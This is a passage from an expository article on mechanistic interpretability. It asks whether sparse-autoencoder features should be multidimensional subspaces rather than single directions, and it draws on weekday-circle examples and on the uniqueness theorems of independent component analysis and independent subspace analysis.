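# Should interpretability units be multidimensional subspaces rather than single feature directions?

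## Features, directions and subspaces

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. There are too many numbers to read one by one, so researchers first break them into smaller units, each of which ideally means something. The most widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, treats every unit as a single direction in the space of possible internal states. A growing number of researchers think that some units are planes or higher-dimensional subspaces, and that a tool limited to single directions splits them into pieces. The disagreement is partly about the mathematical question of when data alone can determine where one unit ends and the next begins, and partly about what real networks contain and what people want to do with the units.

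### A week on a circle

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes them in a series of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token, or for one patch of an image in a vision model. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still study, each activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional activation space.

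A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines it as a function from a subset of the possible inputs to a list of $d_f$ numbers, and calls the feature active on that subset. The definition does not fix $d_f$. One number might be enough for "this text is in French", but the day of the week may need more than one, because the days form a cycle.

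Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle. Pick two perpendicular vectors of length one in activation space, $u$ and $v$, and number the days from Monday ($k=0$) to Sunday ($k=6$). When a token concerns day $k$, the network adds this to the activation:

$$r\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,u+\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,v\right)$$

Here $r$ measures how strongly the day is present. This version is idealised, but Engels and colleagues found weekday circles in GPT-2 small and the larger Mistral 7B.

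A direction is a line through activation space, such as the line along $u$. That line can't distinguish all the days, because Tuesday and Sunday both sit 0.62 of the way out along it and differ only in their positions along $v$. Together, the two directions span a plane, a two-dimensional subspace containing every combination of $u$ and $v$. The circle is a manifold, meaning a curve or curved surface on which the values of a feature lie. It is one-dimensional because one angle identifies the day, but it does not fit on a line.

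*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses "manifold" for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. That these structures meet the strict mathematical definition is a working assumption.

The gap between a manifold's dimension and that of the subspace containing it can be much wider than in the weekday example. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line already holds. A count is one number, so its manifold is a curve, but the curve twists through a subspace of about six dimensions, which captured 95% of the variance among the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. The researchers suggest that the curve twists because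 giving every count its own dimension would waste space, while a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

In the same study, the model did not store the count along a line, even though a linear probe (a regression that predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$). A good fit shows that some direction tracks the count, but it doesn't show what else in the activation changes as the count grows.

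### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they manage it by letting features overlap slightly. Engels and colleagues write the usual version as

$$x(t)=\sum_i v_i f_i(t)$$

where $x(t)$ is the activation for input $t$, each $v_i$ is a direction and each $f_i(t)$ is a single number, zero on most inputs. There are many more features than dimensions, and any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps cause little trouble so long as few features are active at once. To allow for features like the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues replace each direction $v_i$ with a matrix $V_i$ whose columns span a subspace, and each number $f_i$ with a short list of numbers.

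Superposition lets a model store many more features than it has dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions suffice to store $m$ features and read each one back with a linear function, provided at most $k$ are active together. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the decoder may be non-linear, fewer dimensions are enough, about $k\log(m/k)$.

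A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler model that researchers train on a network's activations in order to undo the superposition. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+c),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the atoms, each a direction of length one, and together they form the dictionary. It can be very large: Gurnee and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE with 10 million of them. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix $W$, adds an offset $c$ and sets every negative result to zero, which is all that ReLU does. The surviving coefficients $z_i$ fix how much of each atom goes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, with a constant offset $b$. Training adjusts $W$, $c$, $b$ and the atoms to minimise

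$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of coefficient magnitude. Without it, a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions could reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

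The effect of the penalty is easy to compute for the weekday circle. Coefficients cannot be negative, so one natural way to cover the plane is with four atoms, pointing along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$. With $r=1$ this dictionary reproduces every day exactly, but six of the seven days need two atoms, and the coefficients add up to about 1.27 on average. With seven atoms, one pointing at each day, the reconstruction is still exact, but each day needs only one atom and the coefficients add up to 1. A dictionary with atoms to spare can therefore lower its penalty by using one for each day.

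Engels and colleagues argue more generally that the penalty discourages a solution in which two atoms share a two-dimensional feature, so the SAE is likely to learn many atoms within the feature's plane. None of the seven atoms represents "day of the week" by itself. All seven lie in one plane, so the information is preserved, but the SAE does not group them, and a researcher has to notice the connection afterwards.

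### Linear, one-dimensional and sparse

The usual justification for SAEs is the linear representation hypothesis, but people have used that name for several claims at once, including these three. Linearity is the claim that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. One-dimensionality is the claim that each feature has its own single direction. Sparse addition is the claim that each activation is a sum of only a few of the many available features.

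In a 2024 note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah distinguished linearity from one-dimensionality. He conceded that an influential earlier definition, to which he had contributed, conflated the two by calling a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. His revised definition requires that the representation of two features be the sum of their separate representations, and that a feature's intensity correspond to the length of its vector. A feature can meet both conditions with any number of dimensions.

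The weekday circle passes both tests, and the only property it lacks is one-dimensionality. A token about a Tuesday in Paris can carry the sum of a Tuesday vector and a Paris vector, and a stronger Tuesday signal is a longer vector pointing the same way. The addition is also sparse, because most text has nothing to do with days and so adds no vector in the circle's plane.

Linearity restricts the shape such a feature can take. Each point on the circle has to extend into a ray from zero (or from some shared offset), with angle representing meaning and length representing intensity. Olah regards linearity as a much deeper commitment than one-dimensionality. If some features have several dimensions, most existing methods need only small changes, whereas a failure of linearity would reopen basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

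Engels and colleagues accept the distinction, which developed partly through discussions of an early version of their paper. Their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Usage still varies. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, notes the ambiguity and reserves "linear" for the one-direction picture. Researchers who agree on every fact about the weekday circle can therefore still disagree about whether to call it linear.

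The older evidence for feature directions includes many findings that a linear probe can detect a concept, or that adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model act on it. Olah points out that these results support linearity but would look the same if features had several dimensions. For example, a linear probe for Tuesday finds the ray for Tuesday whether or not the days of the week form a circle.

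One can always describe a plane with two directions or an infinite collection of rays, so it is unclear what makes it one feature rather than several that happen to occur together. Olah tentatively suggests continuity as the criterion. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single feature with a continuous range. Olah also asks whether some pair of directions within the plane is more natural than the others. If so, the case for treating the plane as the unit is weaker.

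Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as single directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, considers the weak version well supported and the strong version probably false.

One of Smith's reasons is that an atom may not have a meaning people can grasp in isolation, though they tend to assume it does. The counter in a program's loop, for example, has a precise job but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Another reason is that adding atoms may not help. If a network stores three colours and three shapes separately, an oversized SAE can learn nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, instead of the six the network uses.

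Smith's other objection is that a system can act on knowledge it does not store anywhere as a separate item. For example, a chess program may prefer one move because of a very deep search, though no internal variable holds the reason. Replacing lines with planes does not answer this objection, because a plane is just as explicit a representation as a line. Smith expected most of the argument to survive a broader definition of an atom.

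### What counts as a unit

Even where features are explicit, linear and sparse, whether a plane is one unit or two depends on what "unit" means. In the statistical sense, a unit is a part of the activation that varies independently of the other parts and that no change of axes can split into smaller independent parts. The weekday plane is one unit in this sense, because each position along $u$ allows at most two positions along $v$. Theorems on unique recovery are about units of this kind. A unit can also be something the network computes with, which later layers read and change as a whole. Or it can be anything a person can usefully label, monitor or adjust.

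These senses can disagree about whether something is one feature or two. Engels and colleagues mention that latitude and longitude might vary independently across place names. A statistical method would then return two separate directions. But a network that estimates the distance between cities would still need both, and most people would find "location" the more natural label.

Gurnee and colleagues used four descriptions of the character count: ten sparse features, a six-dimensional subspace, a curve and a set of 150 probes. The sparse features were good for getting oriented, the subspace for interventions, and the curve for understanding how the model builds and compares counts. They say that sparse features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one object into many small interacting pieces. Working out the curve avoids this tax, but it takes researchers a lot of time and is hard to do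 without already knowing which variable to look for.

Researchers at Goodfire have made the most sustained case for geometric units. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them based there, conclude that future methods should treat geometric objects, and not only directions, as basic. Goodfire's essay describes a curve in a language model along which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". An SAE spread this curve over 23 atoms, and none of their automatic labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", mentions rhyme.

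Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use models that group directions into blocks and allow only a few blocks to be active at once, with free variation inside each. The active blocks show which features are present, and the coordinates within a block show where on its manifold the activation lies. Rotating the axes inside a block changes nothing, so the unit is the subspace rather than any particular set of directions in it. An ordinary SAE is the special case with blocks of size one, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also replaces single atoms with learned subspaces.

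Many researchers still use directions as a workable approximation. Even Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls them useful to anyone who remembers their limits. Some large teams have also moved away from the goal of complete decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team now prefers to work directly on practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. By that standard, a crude direction is worth more than an accurate plane if only the direction helps to catch a misbehaving model.

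A third camp would go back to individual neurons, the coordinates in which the network computes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, and offers this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the architecture already supplies good one-dimensional units, and the problem that SAEs and their multidimensional successors address is smaller than it seemed.

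The question can now take an exact form. Write an activation as

$$x=\sum_{g\in S}V_g f_g+\varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the small set of active features, the columns of $V_g$ span a subspace of dimension $b_g$, $f_g$ holds the coordinates within it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. An SAE sets every $b_g$ to 1. Do the activations of real networks determine a decomposition in which some $b_g$ have to be larger? And if they do, does the network compute with those subspaces as wholes, and can people explain or control it better with them than with the directions that an SAE returns?

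## Theorems on when independent subspaces can be recovered

Long before anyone trained an SAE, signal-processing researchers studied when a mixture of signals determines the original signals. Hyvärinen and Oja's *Independent component analysis* (2000) describes the standard example, in which two people talk at once in a room and two microphones in different places record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) does this by assuming that the voices are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of the other.

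In symbols, ICA assumes

$$x=As$$

where $x$ is the observed vector (for present purposes an activation), $s$ is a list of $n$ hidden sources, each a single number, and $A$ is an unknown invertible $n\times n$ matrix. Each column of $A$ is the direction in which one source moves $x$. Some ambiguity is unavoidable. Doubling a source and halving its column leaves $x$ as it was, and so does listing the sources in another order. By convention, then, every source has mean zero and variance one, after which only the signs and the order remain open.

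The theory in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) needs only the distribution of a single $x$ and makes no assumption about how successive observations depend on one another. This is convenient for language models, where neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

### What covariance leaves open

The covariance of $x$, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together, is $AA^\top$ when the sources are uncorrelated and have variance one. One can estimate this matrix and then "whiten" the data, which means transforming them linearly so that their covariance is the identity. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that the mixing matrix for the whitened data satisfies $AA^\top=I$. It is therefore orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection. Covariance can't determine which orthogonal matrix it is, because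 $Qs$ has identity covariance for every orthogonal $Q$. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this leaves $768\times 767/2 = 294{,}528$ angles undetermined.

The missing information has to come from independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that is equally likely to be $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. The two numbers are uncorrelated but dependent, since if one is 1, the other must be 0. Rotating the axes by 45° puts the four points at the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the new axes, so the new coordinates are independent, each taking one of two values with equal probability. The covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the rotation doesn't change it, and only independence distinguishes the new axes from the old ones.

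This approach cannot separate two Gaussian sources. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on $x_1^2+x_2^2$, so any rotation of the pair has the same distribution, and no amount of data could distinguish the rotations. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* attributes the usual statement to a 1994 theorem by Pierre Comon: if the sources are independent, none is constant, at most one is Gaussian and $A$ is invertible, then the distribution of $x$ determines the sources and the columns of $A$, apart from order and sign.

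The reason is visible with two sources. Take the logarithm of the characteristic function, $\psi(t)=\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{i t\cdot s}$, which encodes the whole distribution. For independent sources it is a sum, $\psi_1(t_1)+\psi_2(t_2)$, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Suppose that rotating the sources by an angle $\alpha$ gives two new variables that are also independent. Then the mixed derivative must vanish along the new axes too, and this works out as

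$$\sin\alpha\cos\alpha\,\bigl(\psi_2''(t_2)-\psi_1''(t_1)\bigr)=0$$

Unless $\alpha$ is a multiple of 90°, a function of $t_1$ alone equals a function of $t_2$ alone, so both are constant. A logarithm with a constant second derivative is quadratic, and only a Gaussian has a quadratic logarithm.

Comon's result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, according to *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022). Under this more general theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one of the recovered components. With whitened data and a single Gaussian source, the non-Gaussian sources take up $n-1$ perpendicular axes, and the Gaussian source must take the remaining one.

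### From lines to subspaces

Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, pointed out that ICA has a unique answer if it looks for lines instead of vectors, because the scale and sign of a column then no longer matter. Cardoso then extended the method from lines, which are one-dimensional subspaces, to subspaces of higher dimension, and illustrated the decomposition with heart recordings. This is now usually called independent subspace analysis (ISA). Coordinates in different subspaces are independent, while those within one subspace may depend on each other in any way. ISA is the decomposition $x=\sum_g V_g f_g$ with no noise and with every feature included in every activation.

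Cardoso's model came without a uniqueness theorem, and as it stands it can't have one, because independent groups can always be merged. Four independent voices can be grouped into two independent pairs in three different ways, into a group of one and a group of three, or into a single group of four. Fixing the group size in advance does not help much. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, observes that an algorithm set to find groups of size $k$ will return something for any data. If the data do not consist of independent groups of that size, the groups are only as independent as the algorithm could make them, and another algorithm may return different ones.

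Theis's remedy is to leave the group sizes unspecified and require each group to be irreducible. A random vector is ISA-irreducible if no invertible linear change of coordinates splits it into two independent parts of lower dimension. A vector can therefore be reducible even if its coordinates are dependent along the original axes. In Hyvärinen and Oja's four-point example, the coordinates are dependent along the original axes but independent along axes rotated by 45°.

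The weekday circle passes this stricter test. If the two coordinates were independent along some pair of axes, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, and the days would form a grid. Seven is prime, so a grid of seven points must be a single line, and the days do not lie on a line. This argument holds regardless of how often each day occurs. Twelve months on a circle are also irreducible, because any grid of twelve points has a row or column with at least three points, and a line meets a circle at no more than two.

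If a model spaced the four seasons evenly around a circle and all four were equally common, their positions would be Hyvärinen and Oja's four points, and ISA would return two separate lines. So a plot in which a feature's values form a ring is not enough to show that the plane is one unit in the statistical sense.

### The uniqueness theorem

With irreducibility in place, the decomposition is unique. Theis stated the result with a short proof sketch, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) presented it again with a toy example, and Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, gave it a full treatment. Suppose that a random vector $x$ has finite covariance and that there are two ways of writing it,

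$$x=A\begin{pmatrix}S_1\\ \vdots\\ S_M\end{pmatrix}=A'\begin{pmatrix}S'_1\\ \vdots\\ S'_{M'}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are invertible and, on each side, the blocks are irreducible and independent of one another. Suppose also that $x$ has no independent Gaussian part, meaning that no linear change of coordinates produces a Gaussian coordinate independent of all the others. Then $M=M'$, and after renumbering the blocks, $S'_i=L_iS_i$ for some invertible matrix $L_i$.

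The columns of $A$ that belong to $S_i$ span the same subspace of activation space as the columns of $A'$ that belong to $S'_i$. So the distribution of the data determines the number of subspaces, their dimensions and their locations, leaving open only the choice of coordinates within each one. A researcher therefore need not decide beforehand whether to look for lines or planes. Some decomposition clearly exists, since one can keep splitting until nothing splits any further. The theorem shows that this process always ends with the same subspaces, regardless of the order of splitting.

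The assumption that $A$ is invertible requires the dimensions of all the blocks to add up to the dimension of $x$. Neural networks with superposition violate this assumption by definition.

The proof extends the two-source calculation. Whiten the data, so that an orthogonal matrix $Q$ connects the two sets of blocks, and consider just two blocks on each side. Let $H_1(t_1)$ and $H_2(t_2)$ be the matrices of second derivatives of $\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{i t\cdot S}$ for $S_1$ and $S_2$. If $S'_1$ and $S'_2$ are independent,

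$$Q_{11}H_1(t_1)Q_{21}^\top+Q_{12}H_2(t_2)Q_{22}^\top=0$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the part of $Q$ that carries $S_j$ into $S'_i$. As before, one term depends only on $t_1$ and the other only on $t_2$, so both are constant. Theis orders the blocks by dimension and shows that if $S_1$ is larger than $S_2$ and $S'_1$ has the same dimension as $S_1$, irreducibility forces $Q_{11}$ to be invertible. One can then cancel it, which leaves $H_1(t_1)Q_{21}^\top$ constant. Either $Q_{21}$ is zero, or the second derivatives for $S_1$ never change along some direction, and then $S_1$ contains a Gaussian coordinate independent of its other coordinates. The assumptions exclude that, so $Q_{21}=0$. Since $Q$ is orthogonal, $Q_{12}$ vanishes too and the blocks line up. Further steps extend the argument to many blocks and to blocks of equal size.

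The proof uses finite covariance to guarantee that the second derivatives exist. The logarithm is undefined wherever the characteristic function is zero, so Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, work mainly with derivatives of the characteristic function itself.

Their paper also covers the Gaussian exception. They write $x=A_NS_N+A_GS_G$, where $S_G$ is Gaussian and independent of $S_N$, and prove that the two subspaces are unique exactly when $S_N$ has as few dimensions as possible. If $S_N$ has more dimensions than necessary, it includes Gaussian coordinates that could have been left in $S_G$, and choosing different ones would give different subspaces. A Gaussian coordinate that depends on the others stays in $S_N$.

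The uniqueness theorem can therefore be used on real data that has Gaussian parts. One collects everything Gaussian and independent into a single subspace, does not try to find axes within it, and applies the theorem to the rest. Theis and colleagues also tested a simple rule that estimates the dimension of $S_N$ by comparing the data with purely Gaussian samples. Over 100 runs on each of seven synthetic mixtures, the estimate was off by one dimension in 1% of runs and correct in the rest.

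Anyone applying the theorem must prove separately that their blocks are irreducible. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (Chen, Hansen and Tong, 2026) does this before applying the theorem to a model of financial shocks, in which each group of hidden variables shares its own pattern of extreme values. It then needs an extra convention to fix the orientation of the axes within each group. The same kind of proof for a language model's features would require first assuming a distribution for them.

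### A circle, a square and a Gaussian

A three-dimensional example makes the conclusions concrete. Let $\theta$ be a uniformly random angle and let

$$S=(\sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ s_3)$$

where $s_3$ is independent of $\theta$ and uniform on an interval. The radius $\sqrt2$ gives each coordinate a variance of one, and the interval for $s_3$ runs from $-\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt3$ for the same reason. An unknown invertible matrix then mixes the three coordinates.

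The circle is irreducible because a linear change of coordinates turns it into an ellipse, whereas two independent coordinates that each range over an interval would fill a parallelogram. The theorem therefore applies, and the data determine a plane and a line, but not axes within the plane, since replacing $\theta$ with $\theta+30°$ gives the same distribution.

Kurtosis, a standard measure of distance from a Gaussian, makes it possible to see what the data contain. For a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance one, it is $\mathbb{E}[y^4]-3$, which is zero for a Gaussian. In the example it is $-1.5$ in every direction within the plane and $-1.2$ along the line. For a direction at an angle $\varphi$ out of the plane, independence gives

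$$-1.5\cos^4\varphi-1.2\sin^4\varphi$$

At 45° this is only about $-0.68$. Mixing the circle with the scalar gives a distribution closer to Gaussian than either one, as the central limit theorem would suggest. The plane and the line therefore both stand out, but no direction within the plane stands out from the others.

If a point spread uniformly over a square replaces the circle, its two coordinates are independent, so the plane is reducible and the data determine three lines. An ICA algorithm can find the sides of the square because the kurtosis in the plane is $-1.2$ along them and $-0.6$ along the diagonals. Hyvärinen and Oja draw the parallelogram that this square becomes after mixing, and note that one could in principle read the columns of $A$ off its edges.

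If the point in the plane instead follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the kurtosis is zero in every direction in the plane and $-1.2$ along the line. The data still determine the plane, as the Gaussian part, but not its axes. The axes are undetermined because every perpendicular pair makes the coordinates independent, whereas no pair does so for the circle. Treating the Gaussian plane as one unit would therefore be only a convention. If $s_3$ were also Gaussian, the data would not determine the plane either.

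A subspace can have recoverable axes even when the variables along them are not independent. Mesters and Zwiernik study otherwise independent variables that share a random volatility, so they are all large or small at the same moments. This makes them dependent, and the usual ICA theorem does not apply, but suitable restrictions on their higher moments can still identify the original axes. This is impossible for a uniform distribution on a circle, or for any other distribution that is unchanged by every rotation. A test for independence is therefore not enough to answer Olah's question about natural axes within a plane.

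### Finding the subspaces

The uniqueness theorem concerns the exact distribution, and a researcher has only samples. One way to estimate the subspaces is joint block diagonalization. For whitened data, compute a family of matrices from fourth-order averages:

$$C_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[x_ix_j\,xx^\top\bigr]-E_{ij}-E_{ij}^\top-\operatorname{tr}(E_{ij})\,I$$

Here $E_{ij}$ has a single 1 in row $i$, column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The subtracted terms are what a Gaussian would give, so purely Gaussian data make every $C_{ij}$ zero. In the circle example, before any mixing, two of these matrices are

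$$C_{11}=\begin{pmatrix}-1.5&0&0\\0&-0.5&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_{12}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\-0.5&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

No rotation makes both of them diagonal, which reflects the dependence within the circle. But every matrix in the family has a $2\times2$ block for the circle and a single entry for $s_3$. If the square replaces the circle, $C_{12}$ is zero and every matrix is diagonal. In real data, an unknown rotation hides the block pattern, so the algorithm has to find one rotation that makes all the matrices block-diagonal at once.

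Theis does this in two stages. An ordinary algorithm first makes the matrices as close to diagonal as it can, and a second procedure then reorders rows and columns to gather the remaining entries into blocks. In a test on 100 noisy $40\times40$ matrices with ten hidden blocks of one to six dimensions, the method found the correct block sizes without taking them as input.

Theis also ran three standard ICA algorithms on a mixture of a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional irreducible source, the same arrangement as the circle and the scalar. None recovered the original mixing matrix in any of 100 runs, as expected, because the plane has no unique axes to recover. JADE and Extended Infomax nevertheless found the correct subspaces, while FastICA did not. JADE and Extended Infomax returned some pair of axes for the plane but did not group them.

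Cardoso had already noticed that ICA often solves the ISA problem except for grouping the coordinates into blocks. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, by Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, explains why this is surprising. ISA tries to minimise the mutual information between blocks, which equals the mutual information among all the individual coordinates minus the sum of the mutual information within each block. An ICA algorithm minimises only the first term, so one might expect it to break up dependent blocks in ways that regrouping could not repair.

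Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that under a certain condition this does not happen, and one can find the ISA solution by reordering the ICA solution. Write $H$ for differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous variable is. Each block $u=(u_1,\dots,u_d)$ has to satisfy

$$H\Bigl(\sum_i w_iu_i\Bigr)\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i^2\,H(u_i)\qquad\text{for every } w \text{ of length one}$$

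The condition requires the entropy of any blend of a block's coordinates to be at least the weighted average of their entropies. Variables from different blocks are independent, so the inequality always holds for them by a classical result about the entropy of sums, and the condition is needed only within blocks. Together, these imply that no rotation can bring the sum of the one-dimensional entropies, which ICA minimises on whitened data, below its value at the true coordinates. The blocks may have different dimensions.

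Several kinds of source meet the condition. Elliptically symmetric sources do, meaning linear transformations of a random vector whose distribution is the same after every rotation. A two-dimensional source also does if a quarter turn leaves its density unchanged. If its entropy is lowest along some direction, it is then equally low along the perpendicular one, and the pair can serve as axes. Certain weakly dependent pairs of variables also qualify.

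The circle meets the condition on both counts. Its projection onto any line through the centre has the same distribution, with an entropy of about 0.80 (in natural units), so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The uniform scalar has an entropy of 1.24, and a Gaussian of the same variance has 1.42. An ICA algorithm that finds the minimum therefore returns $s_3$ and two arbitrary perpendicular axes in the plane. A grouping step can then join those two axes, because the squares of the coordinates along them always add up to 2. A perfect circle has no density in the plane, so its two-dimensional entropy is not finite, but letting the radius vary slightly fixes this and keeps the symmetry.

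The seven weekdays are not covered, because a quarter turn does not map seven evenly spaced points onto themselves and a finite set of points has no density. But if the days are equally common, methods based on fourth-order averages can't distinguish them from a uniform circle, because every average up to fourth order is the same and the matrices $C_{ij}$ are identical. The uniqueness theorem applies to the seven points regardless, since irreducibility doesn't depend on symmetry.

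Beyond these special cases, much of the two-step procedure remains conjecture. In *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz call it an open question which sources satisfy the separation theorem, because their inequality is sufficient but may not be necessary. Póczos and colleagues say there is no proof for general sources, although many algorithms use the idea successfully. Researchers working on block diagonalization had made a similar conjecture, that ordinary diagonalization followed by reordering is enough. Theis proved part of it, showing that a block diagonalization with the best available axes within each block is a local minimum of the ordinary diagonalization cost function. There may be other local minima where an algorithm could stop.

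To group ICA coordinates into subspaces, Póczos and colleagues measure the mutual information between each pair and cluster the coordinates that share the most, much as interpretability researchers later clustered SAE atoms. Their method worked on a 30-dimensional synthetic problem with ten hidden sources of two to five dimensions, but they warn that pairwise comparisons can miss a subspace altogether.

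For example, suppose two numbers are independent coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a third is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so a pairwise method would return three separate lines. But the four possible combinations are the corners of a tetrahedron, and no linear change of coordinates splits them into independent parts. The correct answer is therefore a single three-dimensional block, which is identifiable in principle. A method that uses the fourth-order matrices would miss this block too, because all of those matrices are diagonal.

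### Independence of mechanism

Statistical independence is an awkward criterion for features of text. Suppose a network represents "this text is in French" and "this text is about Paris" with one on-off direction each. Because the two properties tend to occur together, no change of axes makes them independent, and ISA merges them into a plane even if the network stores and uses them separately. The merger would reflect the training text more than the network's organisation.

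*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the observations instead of how often they occur together. The observation is $x=g(s)$, where $g$ is smooth and may be non-linear, and each factor $s_i$ may have several dimensions. Earlier work on non-linear ICA had established that statistical independence alone cannot identify the factors in this setting. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) keeps some statistical independence and adds structural assumptions. For mixtures of one-dimensional sources and irreducible subspaces, it recovers each subspace up to an invertible, possibly non-linear map. *Mechanistic Independence* drops the statistical assumption and uses only the derivatives of $g$.

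Their strictest criterion, Type D, requires different factors to affect disjoint sets of observed coordinates. In an image, each object would have its own pixels, with no shadows or reflections falling across another object. Type M lets the sets overlap so long as neither contains the other. Type S requires the matrix of first derivatives to have fewer non-zero entries when its axes follow the true factors than when they mix them. The Type H$_n$ family requires certain $n$th-order cross-derivatives between factors to be zero. For $n=2$, this means $g$ is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor.

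Each criterion has its own version of irreducibility because, as in ISA, a factor that splits into independent pieces could have those pieces recombined with pieces of other factors. The theorems have a common form. If the true factors are independent and irreducible in the chosen sense, and a learned model reproduces the observations with the same number of factors, also independent in that sense, then the learned factors match the true ones up to order and an invertible map within each factor. Types M and H$_n$ need extra conditions, including limits on how many derivatives are non-zero or on how the higher derivatives overlap.

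At first, this match holds only near each point. To extend it everywhere, Matthes and colleagues assume, among other things, that the space of possible factor values has no holes. They note that one can relax this condition, which matters for a circle because a circle has a hole.

Their framework does not require independence in the data, but it makes other strong assumptions. Every factor must be able to vary freely and smoothly around each of its values, whatever values the other factors take, so seven discrete weekdays would not qualify unless they are treated as samples from a continuous cycle. Near any point, different factor values must also give different observations. Types D, M and S also depend on the individual coordinates of $x$, so rotating the axes of activation space can create or destroy them. Pixels are natural coordinates for an image, but interpretability researchers disagree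 about whether neurons are natural coordinates for a network's activations.

The dimension of a unit also depends on which kind of map a theorem allows. In the circle example, ISA can only use flat subspaces, so it returns a plane and a line, and the weekday feature has two dimensions. In the non-linear setting of Matthes and colleagues, the natural description of the same data has two one-dimensional factors, an angle and a height, and $g$ bends the angle into a circle. The weekday feature then has one dimension.

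Matthes and colleagues consider the sparsity gap behind Type S intractable to optimise directly, so they trained autoencoders with a substitute that penalises factors for affecting the same coordinates. They drew the synthetic factors from a standard normal distribution, which linear ICA can't recover. With two, three or five factors, the substitute was reliable when the factors affected mostly separate coordinates, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

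## How sparse autoencoder assumptions differ from subspace independence

The uniqueness theorem for independent subspaces requires an invertible mixing matrix. Under superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the matrix has more columns than rows and can't be inverted. SAEs are designed for this case, and they rely on sparsity instead of the independence that ISA assumes.

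The formal version of the superposition hypothesis in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does not require features to be independent. The table compares SAE assumptions with those of ISA and the block-sparse models from the first section.

| | Independent subspace analysis | Sparse autoencoder | Block-sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
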